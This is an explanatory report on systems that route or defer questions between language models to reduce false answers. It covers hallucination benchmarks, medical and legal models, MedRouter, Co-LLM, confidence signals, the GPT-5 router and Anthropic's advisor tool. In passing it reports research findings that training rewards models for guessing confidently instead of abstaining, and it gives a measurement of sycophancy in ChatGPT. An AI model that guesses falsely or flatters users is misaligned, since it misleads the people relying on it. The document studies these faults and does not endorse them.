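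Newer models have had both higher and lower conditional rates than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its conditional rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a conditional rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy. Astra's overall rate must therefore have been at least 45% lower than Sol's.

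A model's size still predicts its knowledge better than its tendency to guess. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But Artificial Analysis also reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest conditional rate, 1%, on a later leaderboard for the original benchmark.

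### Two current models on version 1.1

Version 1.1 replaced the original benchmark in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published earlier, along with questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

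At the start of November 2026, the most accurate models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* did not have the lowest conditional rates. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest conditional rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones), at 54, with a conditional rate of 11%.

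Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions falsely. For Carbon, accuracy c follows from the net score and the conditional rate:

c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, so c = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.586

Carbon was therefore right on about 58.6% of the questions and wrong on about 4.6%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also gave almost five times as many wrong answers.

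Some of Fable 5.1's answers may come from another model, because Artificial Analysis tested it with Anthropic's fallback mechanism switched on. When the safety filters flag a question, this mechanism passes it to a different model. With the earlier Fable 5, the fallback was used in about 8% of tasks across all the benchmarks in the general index.

Suppose a cascade sends Fable 5.1 every question that Carbon answers neither correctly nor falsely. The 2025 method no longer gives a useful minimum, because all of Fable's false answers could fall on the 63% of questions that Carbon keeps. The result depends on how often the two models fail on the same questions. The middle estimate below assumes a correlation of 0.46 between their failures, the average Chen measured across 15 models on easier benchmarks.

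| System | Right | False | Partial or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon alone | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.9% |
| Fable 5.1 alone | 68.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Cascade, Fable does as well as on all questions | 83.6% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| Cascade, correlation of 0.46 | 74.2% | 19.1% | 6.6% |
| Cascade, Fable right wherever Carbon is | 67.0% | 24.1% | 8.9% |

In the middle estimate, deferral adds about 16 right answers per 100 questions, but it also adds about 15 false ones, quadrupling their number. That may be worthwhile for a trivia game. In the last row, the cascade gives fewer right answers and more false ones than Fable 5.1 alone. These estimates assume that Fable 5.1 guesses as often on the deferred questions as on others it cannot answer.

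### Why accurate models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to produce likely text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen them cannot work them out. A larger model can remember more of these facts, but not all of them. In the second stage, developers refine the model's behaviour, and most of the benchmarks they use grade by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

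Under Chow's rule, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a false answer. The penalty is 0 on accuracy benchmarks and 1 in AA-Omniscience's net score, so a guess improves the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Whether Fable 5.1 scores better than Fable 5 on the original benchmark depends on how false answers are penalised. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 63.6% of the rest (the conditional rate), or 22.0% of all questions. Fable 5.1's shares of right and false answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher, so its accuracy improved but its net score did not change. With a heavier penalty for false answers, it would score lower than Fable 5.

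Benchmarks have begun to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' general index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low conditional hallucination rate. This gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, though accuracy counts for twice as much.

### Instructions, penalties and search tools

Telling a target model to be careful seems to do little if its training rewarded guessing. GPT-5 had a conditional rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience even though the prompt told it to abstain when unsure. The published comparisons do not include a run without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. In the experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, telling leading 2025 models that false answers carried a heavy penalty hardly made them abstain, but training small models with such a penalty did. A designer who can't retrain the target model may therefore gain more by choosing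 one that already abstains than by rewriting the prompt.

Search tools let a model look up answers it would otherwise have to guess or decline to give. Google's FACTS benchmark tests answers from memory and answers with web search separately. Its grounding section tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document. The table gives the accuracy of three models from late 2025, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

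| Model | From memory | With web search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 46 points when models answered from memory and 11 when they could search. The two parts test different abilities, so search may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that a deferral target's memory matters less when the first model can search. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on grounding but 21 points lower from memory, so, as with AA-Omniscience, doing well on one kind of test did not guarantee doing well on another. FACTS is only a partial check on hallucination because accuracy does not separate false answers from abstentions. Claude 4.5 Opus may have scored low from memory partly because it often declined to answer.

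A weak first model may also search badly. In an example from the AA-Omniscience launch article, a model asked about MCP, which in software usually means Model Context Protocol, might instead search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Jackson and colleagues still suggest that models like Haiku, which know little but often recognise when they don't know an answer, could work well with tools. In the 2025 example, sending Haiku's unanswered questions to a search tool might therefore have added fewer false answers than sending them to GPT-5 without search.

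### Choosing a target by its hallucination rate

The number of false answers a target model adds depends on its accuracy on the deferred questions, A, and its conditional hallucination rate on them, h:

share of deferred questions answered falsely = (1 − A) × h

Suppose Fable 5.1 answers 50% of the deferred questions correctly and Carbon 40%. At their conditional rates on version 1.1, Fable would answer 34% of these questions falsely (0.50 × 0.69) and Carbon 7% (0.60 × 0.11). On hard questions, the conditional rate can matter much more than a moderate difference in accuracy.

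Deferral also cannot add more false answers than the target model would give if it answered every question itself, so a less accurate model can be the better target if it hallucinates less. Suppose Fable 5.1 is the first model, giving false answers to 22% of questions, and an uncertainty signal catches half of them. If the target is Carbon, which gives false answers to 4.6% of all questions, the cascade gives false answers to at most 11 + 4.6 = 15.6%. This limit holds however many right answers the signal also flags by mistake, though the user loses some of those when Carbon abstains.

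A model can have a very low conditional rate and still be a poor choice to defer to. MiniCPM5-1B gave false answers to no more than about 1% of the original questions, but a model of that size probably abstained on nearly all the rest. Deferring to it would be almost the same as abstaining, except that a second model would have to run. Gemini 4 Argon is a less extreme case. Its net score on version 1.1 was no higher than 46 and its conditional rate was 4%, so it got fewer than half of the questions right and between 2% and 4% wrong.

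The best choice can also vary by field. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best balance of right and false answers in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. A designer can compare candidates by running each on a sample of questions the first model would defer, and counting right answers, false answers and abstentions separately.

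## Specialised models as the target: medicine, law and other fields

A system can also defer to a model that specialises in the question's field. This may be a language model trained further on medical or legal text, or a small network built for one kind of data, such as heart recordings. Deferring to a specialised model makes sense only if that model gives fewer false answers in its field than a strong general model would, and if the system can identify which questions to send to it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from medicine.

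### What medical training adds

Comparing a medical model with the general model it was trained from isolates the effect of the medical training, because the two have the same size and age. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares MedGemma 4B with its general base, Gemma 3 4B. Three physicians rated each model's answers to open-ended medical questions. They judged 18.5% of Gemma's answers and 15.4% of MedGemma's to be factually inaccurate, so medical training reduced the share of inaccurate answers by about a sixth. The paper warns that such ratings vary between physicians.

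In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, six of them medical, on 30 medical benchmarks. The medical models almost always did better than the general models they were built from. But the benefit depends on the training. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) tested UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, on two sets of questions about medical terms. UltraMedical did worse than the general version on both and was more overconfident about the terms. The paper's analysis of the model's internal components suggests that the extra training gave too much weight to those that respond to jargon, rather than reorganising the model's stored knowledge. Overconfidence is a serious fault in a target model, because a basic cascade returns the target's answer without checking it.

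### Medical models and the strongest general models

A designer can usually choose a much larger general model instead of a medical one. The table gives win rates from Warner and colleagues for three general models and the best medical one. The win rate is a weighted average of how often a model beats the others.

| Model | Type | Questions with checkable answers | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
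| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | General | 0.663 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | General | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | Medical | 0.598 | 0.568 |

Baichuan M3 beat a general model of the same size on open-ended questions and roughly matched it on the others, but GPT-5.2 beat Baichuan M3 on both types. Medical models can also beat larger general ones. Baichuan M2, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger MiniMax M2. These comparisons use win rates, which measure answer quality and do not separate false answers from abstentions.

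Medical models have done much worse than general ones on tests designed to provoke hallucination. One study compared seven general and four medical models on seven tasks. Some tasks tested reasoning, for example by asking nonsensical questions or offering only wrong options. Others tested recall, for example by asking for an article's title given its number in the PubMed database. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step, while the medical models ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

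This gap does not isolate the effect of medical training, because the general models included some of the strongest available. An earlier round of the same tests used medical models built on early Llama models, such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca. Also, few clinical questions require remembering PubMed numbers. Physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, so deferring to a model that only knows more medicine would not correct them.

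*MedVH* found a similar pattern in models that read medical images. The medical models hallucinated more than the general ones, even though they scored higher on standard medical tasks. Choosing a target by its score on such tasks could therefore increase the number of false answers.

Grading may explain some of the medical models' poor results. In preliminary tests, Warner and colleagues noticed that these models were more likely than others to ignore instructions about answer format, so a strict grading program marked some of their right answers as wrong. The researchers wrote a more lenient program that accepts an option's letter, its text or both.

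Which type of model does better also depends on the task. On *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%). It beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on management plans, an open-ended reasoning task on which the leading general models scored about 96%. A system might therefore defer classification questions to a medical model and treatment questions to a general one.

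A specialised target can also score well mainly because it abstains. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests whether models can use records of medical conversations that span several hospital admissions. MedGemma-27B had the highest overall score among the specialised models, mostly because it abstained on trap questions. It was weak on answerable questions that required information from more than one admission. Another medical model, Lingshu-32B, did better on those but failed to abstain on the trap questions. Deferring to MedGemma-27B would therefore add few answers of any kind, whether false or correct.

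A medical model is also not clearly the better choice for checking another model's answers. *MedHallu* (2025) tested this with 10,000 medical questions and deliberately hallucinated answers. General models could detect hallucinations better than medically trained ones when both received relevant background knowledge. Letting the checker reply "not sure" made its verdicts more precise.

### Specialist networks for heart data

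The case for specialised models is stronger when the question comes with data that language models handle poorly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined GPT-4o with two small networks. One interprets images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and the other interprets written reports of echocardiograms, which are ultrasound examinations of the heart. Each network produces a short diagnosis, and GPT-4o uses both diagnoses and the patient's history to make a decision.

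The researchers tested the system on 613 cases from one hospital. It had to predict whether each patient would be admitted within 180 days, for what reason and how severe the illness would be. AUROC here measures how well a system ranks patients by these outcomes, not the uncertainty of its answers.

| System | Average AUROC over the three tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 |
| With the ECG network | 0.734 |
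| With the echocardiogram network | 0.752 |
| With both networks | 0.798 |

The networks are tiny compared with language models, with 46 million and 10 million parameters. The larger gain came from the echocardiogram network, whose input is text that GPT-4o can also read, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on echocardiogram reports rather than from access to another kind of data. In a separate test on 668 chest X-ray cases, a version with an X-ray network had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.783 for a model built to combine the images and text.

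The system calls the ECG network whenever a case includes an ECG, and uses uncertainty only afterwards. It gives GPT-4o a weight for each network's diagnosis, based on the network's confidence and its disagreement with the others. With only two networks, the disagreement is the same for both, so the weights depend on confidence alone. The average disagreement still contributes to a separate uncertainty score, which the system used to refer 18.6% of cases to a clinician. GPT-4o's predictions were better on the remaining cases.

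Wang and colleagues found that specialised models can improve decisions, but they did not measure hallucination. A wrong prediction about a future admission is not a false statement of fact, so their results do not show how much specialised models reduce false claims.

### Legal research tools

In the best-known tests of specialised legal systems, from 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked three commercial research tools and GPT-4 more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on about 43%.

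Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI shared the lowest overall hallucination rate, about 17%, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only about 20%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, or none, to most of the others. Two other measures rank the tools in opposite orders. The conditional rate, which counts only the questions a tool did not answer accurately, was about 49% for Lexis+ AI (17/35) and 21% for Ask Practical Law AI (17/80). Hallucinations made up about 21% of accurate and hallucinated answers combined for Lexis+ AI (17/82) and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI (17/37).

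All three tools search a legal database before answering, and GPT-4 had none in the test. The lower rates are therefore evidence for the whole product, including search, and not for a legally trained model as a target. Both the products and the general models have changed since. The best general model did well in the 2026 multiple-choice test on Colombian law, though recognising the right option is easier than finding and citing the right case.

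### MedRouter: choosing among medical models

If several specialised models are available, a system also has to choose among them. *MedRouter* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) started from six medical models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, MediX-R1, was the most accurate on all four text benchmarks, but each of the other five was the only model to answer some questions correctly. Over eight benchmarks, the best single model averaged 42.5%. Picking the best model for each benchmark raised this to 43.6%, and a perfect choice for each question would have raised it to 64.3%.

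Much of that last gap may be due to luck. If six models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 82% of the time, and no router could predict which one.

MedRouter chooses which medical models to call from the question alone, so it is a form of pre-generation routing. A fixed model turns the question into a list of numbers, and a small trained network uses these to score each of six medical models. The system calls every model that scores at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring one if none does. A separate general model with about 2 billion parameters then reads the replies and writes the final answer. Its prompt includes a warning that the replies may be wrong or contradict one another.

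Training has two stages. In the first, the router learns from questions with known answers which of the six models gets each one right. In the second, it tries different selections and receives a reward based on the final answer:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right) − ½ × (1 if the general model is right without the replies)

A selection earns a reward of 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, ½ if the answer is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −½ if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The second stage matters because a reply can help even if its conclusion is wrong.

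Cao and colleagues give an example about a patient with meningitis, whose bacteria grew only after the laboratory heated the blood in the culture dish. One medical model correctly named *Haemophilus influenzae* but misdescribed its shape. Another gave evidence against one incorrect bacterium but chose a different wrong answer. A third chose the bacterium that the second had given evidence against. The general model, which had answered incorrectly on its own, combined the useful parts and answered correctly. Of about 19,000 questions, the system answered 332 correctly this way when none of the medical models was right.

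The table gives average accuracy on four text-only benchmarks, on four with images, and on all eight. Cao and colleagues tested two general models as the writer of the final answer.

| System | Text | Images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single medical model | 38.7% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
| Best medical model for each benchmark | 38.7% | 48.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B alone | 30.7% | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B with all medical models' replies | 33.5% | 44.0% | 38.7% |
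| MedRouter with Qwen3.5-2B | 42.2% | 49.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B alone | 34.4% | 39.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B with all medical models' replies | 38.6% | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| MedRouter with Gemma-4-E2B | 43.5% | 48.8% | 46.1% |

MedRouter scored 3.4 to 3.6 percentage points higher than the best single medical model. The paper's headline 8% improvement is a relative gain over another router, which averaged 42.6%. Selection matters, since the same general model did much worse when it read every reply. On one image benchmark, VQA-RAD, MedRouter was less accurate than the best medical model.

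Both stages of training contributed. With Qwen, the first alone gave 43.6%, the second alone 44.8%, and the two together 45.9%. Replacing the reward with a 1 for a right final answer lowered this to 44.7%. That drop is surprising because the term that the full reward subtracts does not depend on which models the router picks, so both rewards favour the same selections. The difference must come from steadier training or from chance. Neither reward penalises model calls, so training does not discourage unnecessary ones, and the router often calls several models.

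Cao and colleagues measured accuracy and did not count abstentions. If the system always answered, its error rate was about 54%, compared with 57.5% for the best single model, which is still far too high for medical use.

### Deferring one token at a time

In Co-LLM, an earlier design that Shannon Shen and colleagues published in 2024, a general model writes most of the answer and defers individual tokens to a specialised model. In a sentence about sotorasib, the general model might write "The drug targets the protein" and the specialised model might add "KRAS G12C".

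At each position, the general model computes a probability d of deferring. During training, the probability of the next token is a mixture of the two models' predictions:

P(token) = (1 − d) × P(token by general model) + d × P(token by domain model)

Training adjusts d to make the correct text as probable as possible, without anyone labelling which model should write which token. Suppose the correct token is the final "C" of "G12C". The general model gives it a probability of 0.2 and the domain model 0.9. With d = 0.1 the mixture gives 0.27, and with d = 0.9 it gives 0.83, so training raises d at this position. Training lowers d for ordinary words that the general model predicts better. In use, the domain model writes a token whenever d is above a threshold.

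Co-LLM therefore learns where the domain model is better, not just where the general model is unsure. A model's confidence alone does not indicate this, as the experiment with the dog specialist showed. In the published tests, which included medical questions, the combined models outperformed each model alone. But training rewards likely text, which is not always true. Co-LLM also needs token probabilities from both models, and both must split text into tokens the same way, which rules out many commercial models.

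### Confidence on specialist questions

MedRouter and Co-LLM train a separate rule for choosing a model. Most cascades instead rely on the first model's own confidence, which can fail in specialised fields. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested confidence as a trigger for retrieval. Qwen2.5-32B first answered each multiple-choice question from memory. If the gap in probability between its two most probable options was below a threshold, the system gave it five retrieved documents and it answered again. Many cascades use the same signal to decide when to call a second model.

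The researchers used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. MedQA has questions from US medical licensing exams, the MMLU-Pro questions cover health and biology, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten options each. The AUROC in the table is for the model's confidence.

| Benchmark | Right from memory | Right with documents | Change | AUROC | Answers corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
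| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 | 11 / 13 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 | 23 / 17 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 | 66 / 13 |

Retrieved documents helped most on the specialist questions, where confidence was no better than chance. Confidence worked well on the exam questions, but documents made little difference there. On MedXpertQA, the best threshold retrieved documents for every question. The counts of corrected and spoiled answers imply accuracy changes of −0.4, +1.2 and +10.6 points, which differ slightly from the reported changes but follow the same pattern.

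Other signals did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, the model's stated confidence and three scores based on token probabilities each had an AUROC of about 0.39. An AUROC below 0.5 would mean the model was more confident when wrong, but the sample had so few right answers that the gap between 0.39 and 0.5 is close to the margin of error. Agreement among five samples reached only 0.522, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

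She and colleagues also tried to repair the signal. They refer to five methods but give results for four, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.507. Two of the four could not have helped, because reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 0.494, and stretching them without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Of the other two, one gave more weight to questions that resembled the exam questions, and the other combined this weighting with stretching. The failure of these two is better evidence that the signal contained nothing to recover.

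Even a perfect signal would have gained little on the specialist questions. The model got 74 of the 500 right from memory. A system that recognised all 74 and retrieved documents only for the other 426 would have avoided the 13 cases where retrieval made a correct answer wrong, raising accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over always retrieving. It would have skipped only 15% of the searches. When a first model is wrong on most questions in a field, using retrieval or another model every time is nearly the best policy, however good the signal is.

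The document collection held only 10,000 documents, all from the MedQA training set, so it matched only one of the three benchmarks. A larger collection of specialist literature might have helped more on MedXpertQA. Oddly, the exam material helped most on a benchmark it did not match. There was no control using irrelevant documents, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the MedQA documents.

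A further test asked five much larger models to state their confidence on 200 questions per benchmark.

| Model | MedQA: right | MedQA: AUROC | MedXpertQA: right | MedXpertQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
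| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

She and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds for all five models, but the figures show only that confidence was a poor guide on specialist questions for every model, including the most accurate. For DeepSeek and Kimi, it was also a poor guide on exam questions, so it had little room to get worse. The MedQA figures are also imprecise, because DeepSeek got only 8 of the 200 questions wrong. The comparison gives no results for these models with documents, so it does not show that retrieval would have helped them most on the specialist questions.

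With its two general models, MedRouter answered 72% and 74% of MedQA questions correctly, and about 17% of the text questions in MedXpertQA. The large general models scored 87% to 96% on MedQA and 31% to 58% on MedXpertQA, though on smaller samples. Routing among small medical models may suit a hospital that must run everything on its own computers, but a designer who can use a large general model would probably gain more by using one.

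### From retrieval to a second model

The poor performance of confidence signals on specialist questions should carry over from retrieval to deferral. The system computes the signal from the first model before it retrieves a document or calls another model, so the signal's AUROC for the first model's errors is the same in both cases. If that AUROC is near 0.5, a cascade can beat random deferral only if the signal happens to predict where the target model will succeed.

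The finding that confidence works only where help adds little is less likely to hold when the help is a stronger model. Documents added 2.4 points on MedQA, but replacing Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3.7-Plus would raise accuracy from about 72% to 94%, judging by the two samples. Confidence would then be useful where the stronger model also adds a lot. With an AUROC of 0.781 for the first model's errors, Bouchard's formula gives an average gain over random deferral of 3 to 6 percentage points, provided that confidence predicts the target's errors no worse than chance.

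On MedXpertQA, deferring every question would raise accuracy for the same pair of models from about 15% to 58%. Each 10% of questions deferred would add about 4 points, regardless of which questions they were, so the sensible policy is to defer them all. About 42% of the answers would still be wrong, and the target model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.614, would be a weak basis for deciding when to abstain.

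All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Ten plausible options may lead a model to pick a wrong answer confidently, while free-text answers might vary more between samples and reveal more of the model's uncertainty. She and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to open-ended clinical reasoning or to other fields.

For fields where nobody has tested the signal, they recommend deferring by default and using confidence only where tests have shown that it works. They suggest distrusting any signal with an AUROC below 0.55 on the hardest questions available. Applying that rule takes a large sample, because even with 500 answers, 74 of them right, the margin of error is about 0.07, too wide to separate 0.55 from chance. Hou and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their telecom cascade by setting its thresholds on labelled telecom questions.

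Recognising the field of a question is easier than recognising an error. One of the failed repairs included a small classifier that could distinguish specialist questions from exam questions but could not predict which specialist questions the model would get right. A designer could use such a classifier to send every specialist question to the stronger model, and use confidence only to decide which exam questions to send.

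## What deployed systems show

OpenAI introduced the best-known commercial router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It also selected a model based on the kind of question rather than uncertainty about an answer.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The system routed questions by estimated difficulty before generating an answer, since none of these factors measures uncertainty about an answer.

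OpenAI kept training the router on three kinds of data: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Correctness data can teach a router which questions the fast model tends to get wrong. The other two are less reliable for this, because a user may switch models to avoid waiting or prefer a fluent but false answer.

In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, OpenAI separately tested the models on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access checked the claims in each response and agreed with human checkers on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the checking model had usually found errors that the people missed.

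| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (earlier fast model) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 (earlier reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 gave about 45% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-4o and about 80% fewer than o3. Both figures compare a new model with an old one, so neither measures the effect of routing questions between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models. The fast model's improvement may come partly from saying less, since it made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o. The reasoning model made more correct claims and fewer false ones than the fast model, which makes it a promising model to defer uncertain answers to.

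The reasoning model's advantage over the fast model was much smaller without web access. On SimpleQA, the reasoning model answered 40% of questions falsely and the fast model 47%, a relative reduction of 15%. In the browsing test, the reasoning model gave 59% fewer responses with a major error. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that the reasoning model was better mainly at using sources and only slightly better at recalling facts or admitting ignorance.

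ChatGPT also switched models to limit costs. Once users reached their usage limits, a mini version of each model took over. Because the mini reasoning model often abstained, it gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than the full one (26% against 40%), but also less than half as many correct ones.

### The launch fault and the retreat from automatic routing

The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the automatic switch between models had failed for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" (reposted in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust the router's decision boundary and to make it clearer which model was answering. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) describes the wider disappointment with the release.

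This accident is weak evidence about hallucination. Even if the fault sent every conversation to the fast model, OpenAI's test suggests that about 11.6% of responses would have contained a major error, far fewer than with GPT-4o or o3, which GPT-5 had just replaced. Users could have been right that the answers were worse in depth or style and still have received fewer false statements than the week before.

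The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users also found the router itself opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI responded by letting users choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model.

Over the following year, OpenAI moved most of the choice from the router to the user or the model itself. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, the fast model could decide when to think before responding, although Willison noted in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* that the automatic mode still routed between models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record two later changes. In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan, "to maximize choice", so they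 got the fast model unless they asked for more reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI made automatic switching an optional setting for paying users. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* still listed an automatic mode for organisations when GPT-5.5 was current.

*OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, an opinion piece in The Decoder, argues that OpenAI should have kept the router and taught users that slower answers are often better. Removing the router for free users in December didn't test that view, because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. Any change in those users' error rates would have reflected both the new model and the loss of routing.

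In August 2026, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and slow answers on the Plus and Pro plans. By late October, users on these plans set the amount of thinking with a slider, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT Business kept a setting that automatically adds thinking to quick answers. Extra thinking by the same model may correct errors, but it is not deferral, because no second model receives the question.

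### What triggers a switch in current products

ChatGPT Voice can call another model during a spoken conversation when it needs to search or reason through harder questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), the release notes on its Hungarian help page, announced in September 2026 that Voice could call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for these tasks.

ChatGPT's Fast answers feature, introduced in April 2026, responds immediately if a question needs no personal context and ChatGPT has a "high-confidence answer ready". Otherwise, ChatGPT responds in the usual way. This resembles the accept-or-defer step of a cascade, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how ChatGPT measures confidence or whether a different model produces the usual response.

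Anthropic's advisor tool comes closest to deferral among these services. A developer pairs a cheaper model, the executor, with a stronger one, the advisor. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) explains that the executor carries out the task and consults the advisor when it reaches a decision it "can't reasonably solve". The advisor reads the whole conversation and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The executor then continues and writes the final output itself.

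With Anthropic's advisor tool, unlike in a cascade, the weaker model (the executor) uses its own judgement rather than a numerical signal and a threshold to decide when to consult the stronger model. The executor also still writes the answer, guided by the stronger model's reply, so it can misapply good advice. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes the tool as a weaker fit for single questions and answers, where there is nothing to plan, and most hallucination benchmarks consist of such questions.

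| Service | What happens | Trigger | Deferral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 router (2025) | Router picks the fast or the reasoning model | Estimated difficulty, tools, user's request | No |
| ChatGPT Voice | Voice model calls a stronger model | Need to search, difficulty | No |
| ChatGPT usage limits | Another model takes over | Cost | No |
| ChatGPT sensitive conversations (2025) | Another model takes over for a message | Safety policy | No |
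| ChatGPT Fast answers | Ready answer replaces the usual response | Confidence, no need for personal context | Possibly |
| Anthropic's advisor tool | Executor asks a stronger model for guidance | Executor's judgement that it needs help | Partly |

Anthropic's published results for the advisor cover task success and cost. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 19.7% of 1,266 questions alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The scores do not separate false answers from abstentions, so they do not show whether the advisor reduced hallucination. Haiku with the advisor cost more than Haiku alone. It cost 85% less than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 alone but scored lower.

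For Sonnet 4.6, the advisor raised the score on a set of programming tasks by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. This comparison is less controlled because Sonnet alone used extended thinking, while Sonnet with the advisor had thinking switched off and a system prompt written for the purpose. Some of the saving may come from switching off thinking, and some of the gain from the prompt.

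### What live use can show about false answers

OpenAI has published a live comparison of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which is a different fault from hallucination. It graded a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product at the same time. Sycophancy was less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

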